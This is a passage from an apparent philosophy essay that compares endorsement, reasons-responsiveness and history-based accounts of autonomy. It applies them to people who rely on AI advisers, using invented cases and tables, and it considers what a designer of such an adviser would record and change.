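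Lang's answer about politics is better, since Helen could have aspired to improve nurses' conditions. But she told the adviser that she wanted people to rely on her, and an adviser that works only from that aspiration may never mention the union.

### Predicting what a person has to decide

A separate argument against personal advisers doesn't depend on who controls them. Queloz (2025) argues that truth about values is "asystematic". In some subjects, the truths fit together well enough that an AI system can work out new ones from those it has. Values conflict, so knowing many truths about what matters doesn't let anyone infer the rest, and people have to play a larger part in practical thinking. Leuenberger (2025), in *Against Personalized AI Moral Advisors*, takes up his point that practical deliberation is personal and argues that it favours generalist advisers over personalised ones,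 though it might seem to do the opposite. Queloz (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of AI Moral Advisors*, develops her argument and concludes that both kinds are limited because values are asystematic.

He complains, in a line Lang quotes, that the personal kind "seeks to predict what the agent must decide". Helen's record in year four pointed towards staying near her mother. But if she was deciding what sort of person to be, the record could not contain the answer, because her choice would be part of what made it true. Lang agrees that an adviser can help with the burden of deciding but should not remove it. He thinks the objection defeats only advisers that dictate to their users, and that co-reasoning leaves the decision to Helen. That is a fair answer about who decides, but Lang's adviser still starts by predicting which reply will bring her closer to a modelled self, so the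 prediction influences the conversation before she has said anything about the job.

A generalist adviser that only set out what anyone in Helen's position might consider wouldn't be neutral either. The chatbots in the experiment by Rahman and colleagues had no personal profiles of the participants and recommended nothing, yet systems from three companies shifted people's priorities in much the same direction. If that happened to Helen every time she asked for help, a generalist without a memory could not show her the pattern, whereas a personal adviser could if she thought to ask.

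## Where the three accounts agree and where they conflict

Even if an adviser showed Helen the pattern in her choices, she would still have to decide which facts about it matter, and each account picks out different ones. The table gives the verdicts on the seven cases and the fact behind each verdict. The persuasion experiments have two rows because accurate argument and one-sided help get different verdicts.

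| Decision | Endorsement | Reasons-responsiveness | History-sensitive accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joan sells her father's boat | Hers, because she wants to obey the AI; doubtful if she must also endorse this sale | Hers only if a good reason to keep the boat would have stopped her | Probably hers, because she chose the policy herself |
| Owen approves the bakery's loan | Unsettled: he may have no attitude to following the system | His if facts about the bakery would have reached him and stopped him | Depends on whether he came to trust the system by judging it |
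| Beth spends Sunday working | Hers: she approves of her new values | Hers: she would leave if a friend fell ill | Not hers: brainwashers installed those values overnight |
| The deferential wife moves to Minneapolis | Hers: she wants her husband's wishes to guide her | Probably hers on Fischer and Ravizza's test, doubtful on Wolf's | Depends on how she learned to defer |
| Tess sends the chatbot's message | Depends on whether "perfect" meant the act or only the prose | Hers if news of a death in his family would have stopped her | Unknown: one conversation doesn't show how her reliance began |
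| Leon stops believing in the moon hoax | His: he is glad of the correction | His: the evidence changed his mind | His: he weighed the argument and could have rejected it |
| Marta signs her letter to the school | Hers: she agrees with every sentence | Doubtful: the assistant would have offered the same reasons whatever the facts | Unclear: writing the view may have made her believe it |
| Helen takes the job 200 miles away | Hers: it fits her values in year four | Hers if her mother's illness would have stopped her | Divided: she used her own judgment, but in year one she would have refused this life |

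All three accounts clearly count Leon's change of mind as his own. Only Beth's case produces a clear conflict, since she passes two tests and fails the third on undisputed facts. In most of the other rows, the verdict depends on missing facts. Two people who agree completely about autonomy may still disagree about Tess because they imagine her evening differently. We have to fill in the missing facts to find out where the accounts themselves disagree.

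### Eight people with one record

Nadia, an invented user, runs a catering business. In one year she puts fifty questions to an AI adviser, about menus, staff, rent and a loan to her cousin, and accepts 48 of its recommendations. The adviser meets the five conditions for manipulation-free counsel. Her record could belong to eight different people, depending on the answers to three questions:

- On reflection, does she approve of acting on the adviser's recommendations?
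- If there had been good reason to reject one of the 48, would she usually have noticed it and acted on it?
- Did her trust in the adviser, and the values it serves, form without anything bypassing her own judgment?

If the answer to the last question is no, something other than the adviser is probably the cause. For example, a former partner may have spent years convincing her that she could not run anything. The two recommendations she turned down don't help to identify her, since she may have had a good reason for rejecting them or been irritable that day.

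In its pure form, each account depends on the answer to only one of these questions. The accounts therefore agree only when all three answers are the same, which happens in two of the eight possible combinations.

The next table introduces Pat. *Autonomy, Evidence-Responsiveness, and the Ethics of Influence*, by Niker, Felsen and colleagues, takes him from a paper by Blöser and colleagues. Pat is 70 and believes that children can flourish only if their parents are married. He formed this belief freely half a century ago, and it fits everything else he thinks. His unmarried son's children are flourishing in a stable home, but Pat cannot reconsider the belief.

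| Endorses | Responds to reasons | Acceptable history | Who is like this | Verdict with added conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Leon; the Ruth who would have refused night shifts | Own decision on all three accounts |
| Yes | Yes | No | Beth | Not her own on any |
| Yes | No | Yes | Pat; Joan, if no reason could have stopped the sale | Split |
| Yes | No | No | The deferential wife, if her husband trained her to doubt herself and no reason could now reach her | Not her own on any |
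| No | Yes | Yes | Owen, if he reads every file but hates relying on the software | Split |
| No | Yes | No | Christman's revolutionary, if she disowns the devotion that torture produced but can still weigh each order | Not her own on any |
| No | No | Yes | Mele's Alice, who carefully chose her addiction and now cannot shed it | Not her own on any |
| No | No | No | An addict who hates a craving that someone else secretly induced | Not his own on any |

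The last column uses fuller versions of the accounts, because few philosophers hold the pure ones. Fischer and Ravizza add that the mechanism must be the person's own, which makes her past relevant. Christman also requires competence, and his test of non-alienation works much like endorsement. Gerald Dworkin's endorsement account, as Knutzen describes it, also requires "procedural independence", which means roughly that nobody has coerced or manipulated the person.

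Suppose that an acceptable history is enough for both Fischer and Ravizza's ownership and Dworkin's procedural independence, and that Dworkin requires people to identify with their motives, as he did at first. Then Dworkin's account requires endorsement and an acceptable history, Fischer and Ravizza's requires responsiveness and an acceptable history, and Christman's requires endorsement, an acceptable history and some competence. These three accounts agree about six of the eight people. Frankfurt's account has no condition about the past, and if it replaces Dworkin's, the three agree about four.

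This agreement is not very impressive, because each added condition gives people another way to fail, and in five of the six cases where the accounts agree, they agree that the decision is not the person's own. The supposition also hides differences. Fischer and Ravizza ask whether someone has taken responsibility for the way she decides. Beth might do that a month after the brainwashing, and the accounts would then disagree about her again.

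Even on the generous reading, the accounts disagree about two groups of people. The first are glad to rely on an adviser but have stopped noticing reasons to reject what it recommends. The second check everything it recommends but wish they didn't rely on it. An honest and very good adviser could easily have users of both kinds.

### Why the answers are hard to fix

The table treats each answer as a plain yes or no, but within each account there is a dispute about how to reach it.

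For endorsement accounts, Tess's message raised a dispute about which of a person's attitudes counts. Knutzen's example suggests that when a person holds an attitude matters less than how settled it is. He imagines the executor of a will that leaves money to an organisation the executor despises. If the dead woman chose it on a whim, and would have despised it too had she looked into it, her wish carries less weight than if it reflected her lasting convictions. By the same reasoning, Tess's "perfect" at eleven at night would count for less. This is less useful for Helen, whose settled attitudes in year one and year five are opposed.

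Philosophers disagree about which process a test of responsiveness should examine, as the ten versions of the bakery's application showed, and about what counts as a reason. Knutzen distinguishes reasons as a person sees them, reasons as her evidence indicates, and reasons as they are. In an example he takes from Mele, King George governs on information that his ministers have selected to suit themselves. He responds faultlessly to his evidence but issues decrees that he has good reason not to issue. Knutzen holds that the king believes autonomously but does not rule with full autonomy. Leon is in a similar position over the leaking factory, although nobody has deceived him. His belief about the leak is his own if responsiveness means responding to his evidence, but that is doubtful if it means responding to the facts.

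The dispute about history is over how far back to look. Nadia may have spent months checking the adviser before she trusted it, but she may also have learned as a child to trust anyone who sounded sure. If we go back far enough, we find influences that nobody chose. If we go back only to Monday morning, Beth reasons her way to the office like anyone else. Even a good history usually includes a period in which no one decided anything. Niker and colleagues use the term "pre-authorisation" for letting some sources influence one's decisions with less scrutiny than others. Ideally a person would do this deliberately, but Niker and colleagues think it normally happens as it does between friends, who come to rely on each other without noticing.

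Finally, the answers may differ between a single decision and a person's life as a whole, as they do for addicted smokers who otherwise run their lives well. Rubel, Castro and Pham, in *Algorithms and Autonomy*, describe the reverse case of Bari, who lives in an isolated community that expects her to cook, care for relatives and obey her husband, but who has a good deal of freedom in how she does so. Nadia could be like the smokers, unable to judge a lease but still running her business well, or like Bari, choosing each menu thoughtfully within a business plan she never considered.

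### Requiring all three, or measuring each

One response to the conflict is to require the conditions of all three accounts. Laitinen and Sahlgren (2021), in *AI Systems and Respect for Human Autonomy*, come close to this when they say that fully autonomous people act on "reasons they can understand and endorse", with no history of manipulation. The people in the standard counterexamples then fall short of full autonomy for the right reasons: Beth because of her history, Pat because of his evidence and Alice because she rejects her craving.

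The drawback of requiring all three is that only one of the eight Nadias passes. Laitinen and Sahlgren are describing autonomy "in the fullest sense", and the requirement is plausible as an ideal but would be alarming as a minimum, because people who fall below the minimum lose the right to decide for themselves. A woman who resents her bank's software but checks every file should not need anyone's permission to approve a loan. Requiring all three also brings in every dispute from the last few paragraphs, since a verdict now needs an agreed moment, mechanism and starting point.

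A gentler response treats the three accounts as dimensions of autonomy, each a matter of degree. Nadia could then be high on endorsement, middling on responsiveness and uncertain on history, and nobody would have to classify her as simply autonomous or not. Laitinen and Sahlgren's model also has several dimensions, though they don't match the three accounts. It covers a person's capacities, the duties these create for others, the respect she gets, her self-respect, whether she exercises her autonomy, and outside resources such as money and information.

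Knutzen uses two examples to argue against adding up the scores. Randy has money, ability and good options but plays video games all day, although he thinks he should do something better. Hassan, a refugee, has very few options but works hard and inventively with what he has. Randy has a freedom that Hassan lacks, but Hassan makes better use of his abilities. A total would hide this difference, so Knutzen would say only that each is more autonomous in one respect.

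Treating autonomy as a matter of degree along several dimensions is a good way to describe people, but it doesn't settle what to do. A surgeon must either operate or not, even when the patient is only partly autonomous. Somebody has to set a threshold, and the three accounts conflict again over which dimension to set it on.

Rubel and colleagues try to avoid choosing between accounts of autonomy. They compare Christman with Marina Oshana, who thinks autonomy depends on a person's actual power over her life. Oshana imagines an independent, successful professional who longs to be subservient to a controlling partner. Oshana considers her autonomous because she has the power to run her life, while Christman does not because she is alienated from the way she lives. Rubel and colleagues point out that both can agree that she is alienated and that her circumstances don't constrain her, which are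 the facts that matter morally. They therefore treat authenticity as evidence of autonomy, but not as necessary or sufficient for it.

This works well for their own subject, automated decisions about sentencing or teachers' jobs, where there is usually a wrong to identify. It helps less with Nadia, whose adviser wrongs nobody. If she is content and has stopped noticing reasons, there is no alienation to use as evidence. The approach does raise a question that the three accounts leave out, whether she could manage without the adviser if its owner changed the terms.

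### Several things under one name

Perhaps the accounts seem to conflict only because they describe different things. Knutzen reports that Nomy Arpaly and Manuel Vargas have both raised this possibility, without settling on it. Vargas, reviewing a collection of essays on autonomy, suspected that they shared a subject "only in name". On this view, it is true both that Beth acts on values she approves of and that she is living out the dean's plan, so there is no conflict between the accounts.

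If "autonomy" does not name a single thing, Knutzen sees two possibilities. The word might be like "phlogiston", the substance that chemists once thought escaped from burning things, in which case we should drop it. Or it might be like "jade", which names two different minerals, in which case we could keep it as long as we remembered that it names different things. He finds it hard to accept dropping the word, because medical consent and the case against paternalism depend on it. He also finds the comparison with jade unstable, since there is little reason to keep one name for things that have nothing in common.

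His reply is stronger against dropping the word in law than against dropping it in a particular argument. Someone who wants to know whether to worry about Nadia can just ask whether she would notice a bad lease, without using the word. Still, the view makes it puzzling that Beth's case troubles people. If approving of one's values were unrelated to having formed them oneself, it would be odd to feel that one casts doubt on the other.

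### Making reasons basic

Knutzen accepts that there are several ideas of autonomy and tries to connect them through one. On his "reason-first" account, a person is more autonomous the better she can recognise and act on the reasons there really are. In his view, being true to oneself still matters, because others owe some respect to a person's deep convictions and because a distinctive outlook is worth developing. But he thinks a self of one's own is worth much more if one attends to things that matter.

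He argues for this partly by attacking the alternatives. Knutzen (2020), in *The Trouble with Formal Views of Autonomy*, classes both Frankfurt's and Christman's theories as "formal", because neither requires any ability to recognise genuine reasons. This puts endorsement and history on the same side, against responsiveness. He has three complaints:

1. We think well or badly of people for how they use their autonomy, which makes sense only if they are responsible for what they do, and he doubts that formal views can explain that responsibility.
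2. Formal views treat facts and values differently for no good reason. Ignorance of the facts seems to reduce a person's autonomy, so it is odd if blindness to what matters never does.
3. Formal views cannot explain why autonomy deserves so much protection. We let adults make bad choices that we would stop a child from making, and the best explanation seems to be that adults can answer for their own lives.

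A critic could accept the first and third complaints as points about responsibility and still agree with Garnett that people may govern themselves badly. Another worry is political, because someone has to decide which reasons are real. Knutzen replies that the right to decide could depend on a modest level of ability, with officials not grading people above that level, and that the state may have no business promoting autonomy at all. He also separates having an ability from using it well. Randy has the right to stay on the sofa, although nobody would call him a good example. Likewise, Nadia would keep her right to decide if she could catch a bad recommendation but seldom checked.

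Beth remains the hard case, since she responds to reasons as well as Ann does. A defender could draw on another part of the theory, Knutzen's idea of elective control. He thinks that reasons often leave several good options open, and that people shape their lives by choosing among them. Beth had chosen one good life from several, and the dean replaced it with another, making a choice that reasons had left to her.

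If that is right, it applies to honest advisers too. A user could respond to every reason and still let an adviser settle every open question in her life, as the bank's system settled Owen's choice between the bakery and the bookshop.

### Choosing the account by its purpose

The remaining option is to decide first why we want to know whose decision it is. Gary Watson, whose theory of values applied to Joan, later distinguished two kinds of responsibility. An act is attributable to someone if it reflects what she is like, and she is accountable for it if others may fairly blame or punish her. Knutzen suggests that theories about a person's deeper self suit attributability and reasons-responsiveness suits accountability. The same approach can apply to choices made with heavy advice.

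Suppose Nadia takes on a fish supplier that the adviser recommended, and forty wedding guests fall ill. To decide whether to blame her, we need to know whether she would have noticed a warning sign, such as a van without refrigeration. Whether she was glad to follow advice hardly matters. If she consents to a knee operation on the adviser's recommendation, the surgeon should ask whether she understands and wants it, but should not investigate how she came to trust the adviser. If a friend worries that Nadia is losing the ability to run her business, neither test is enough. The friend needs to know what Nadia could do two years ago and how she came to stop doing it.

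These answers can differ without contradicting each other. People are often bound by contracts they signed without reading, even when nobody would blame them much for the terms. Nadia's agreement with the supplier could likewise be valid even though she was in no position to judge it.

Interested parties may choose the purpose that suits them. A company could cite Nadia's satisfaction when regulators ask whether she relies on its adviser too much, then cite her ability to notice problems when she sues over the fish. Fixing the purpose before anyone knows the verdict would reduce this risk. Another difficulty is that someone may ask the question for no practical purpose. Nadia may wonder whether she is living her own life when she has nobody to blame and nothing to sign. Telling her that the answer depends on why she wants to know would be little comfort, though she could reasonably reply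 that she is trying to decide whether to change anything.

Even so, this seems the most workable response for people who have to act. It explains why each account attracts support, and a surgeon can use it before philosophers agree about Beth.

### What a designer would record and change

The five responses would lead the designer of Nadia's adviser to do different things.

| Response | What to record | What to change |
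|---|---|---|
| Require all three | Whether she approves of her reliance, catches bad advice, and formed the habit by her own judgment | Ask for her own view before giving a recommendation whenever one of these is missing |
| Measure separate dimensions | A separate reading for each, repeated over time | Work on whichever has fallen, and never publish a combined score |
| Treat "autonomy" as several things | Specific facts, such as how often she edits a draft | Describe each feature by what it does, and stop calling features "autonomy-preserving" |
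| Make reasons basic | Which facts she saw, and which ones changed her mind | Put the facts that could overturn a recommendation first, and decline to rank options that the reasons leave open |
| Choose by purpose | Warnings shown, for blame; what she understood and wanted, for consent; what she can do unaided, for protecting her abilities | Keep these records apart, and state what each is for |

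Some of these records are easier to collect than others. A designer can ask whether Nadia approves, but Niker and colleagues stress that feeling in control is not the same as being in control. In their studies, people judged an influence on a decision less objectionable when it came from a source that shared their outlook. This held after controlling for familiarity with the source. People might therefore give a well-liked adviser excellent ratings for autonomy even if they had stopped scrutinising it.

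Responsiveness is harder to measure. The adviser could test Nadia with an occasional bad recommendation, much as researchers could test people like Tess with flawed drafts. Unless she had agreed in advance, though, this would break the condition that the adviser tell the truth. The adviser could instead sometimes ask what she would do before making a recommendation. That would break no condition, and over the years it would show whether her own judgment was improving or fading. But a record of everything Nadia noticed, missed and once believed would be very useful to anyone who wanted to manipulate her, so she should hold it herself.

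The designer may still face a conflict that no record can settle. Laitinen and Sahlgren think that AI systems have no duties but ought to be a certain way, as a clock ought to show the time, and that designers and others responsible for the systems have a duty to make them so. Among the norms they list are that a system should support people's autonomy and discourage them from deferring to it, and that it should not interfere with a person's decision about what is best for her. Suppose that Nadia has thought about her reliance, likes it and wants the adviser to stop asking for her opinion first. To discourage deference, the adviser would have to keep asking, but that would override her decision.

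Choosing by purpose helps a little here. Nadia's skill at picking napkins doesn't need protecting, so the adviser can stop asking her about them. If she is deciding whether to lend her cousin the year's profits, the adviser can honour her request and still put the best reason for refusing the loan at the top of its answer, where she will see it even if she isn't looking for it.
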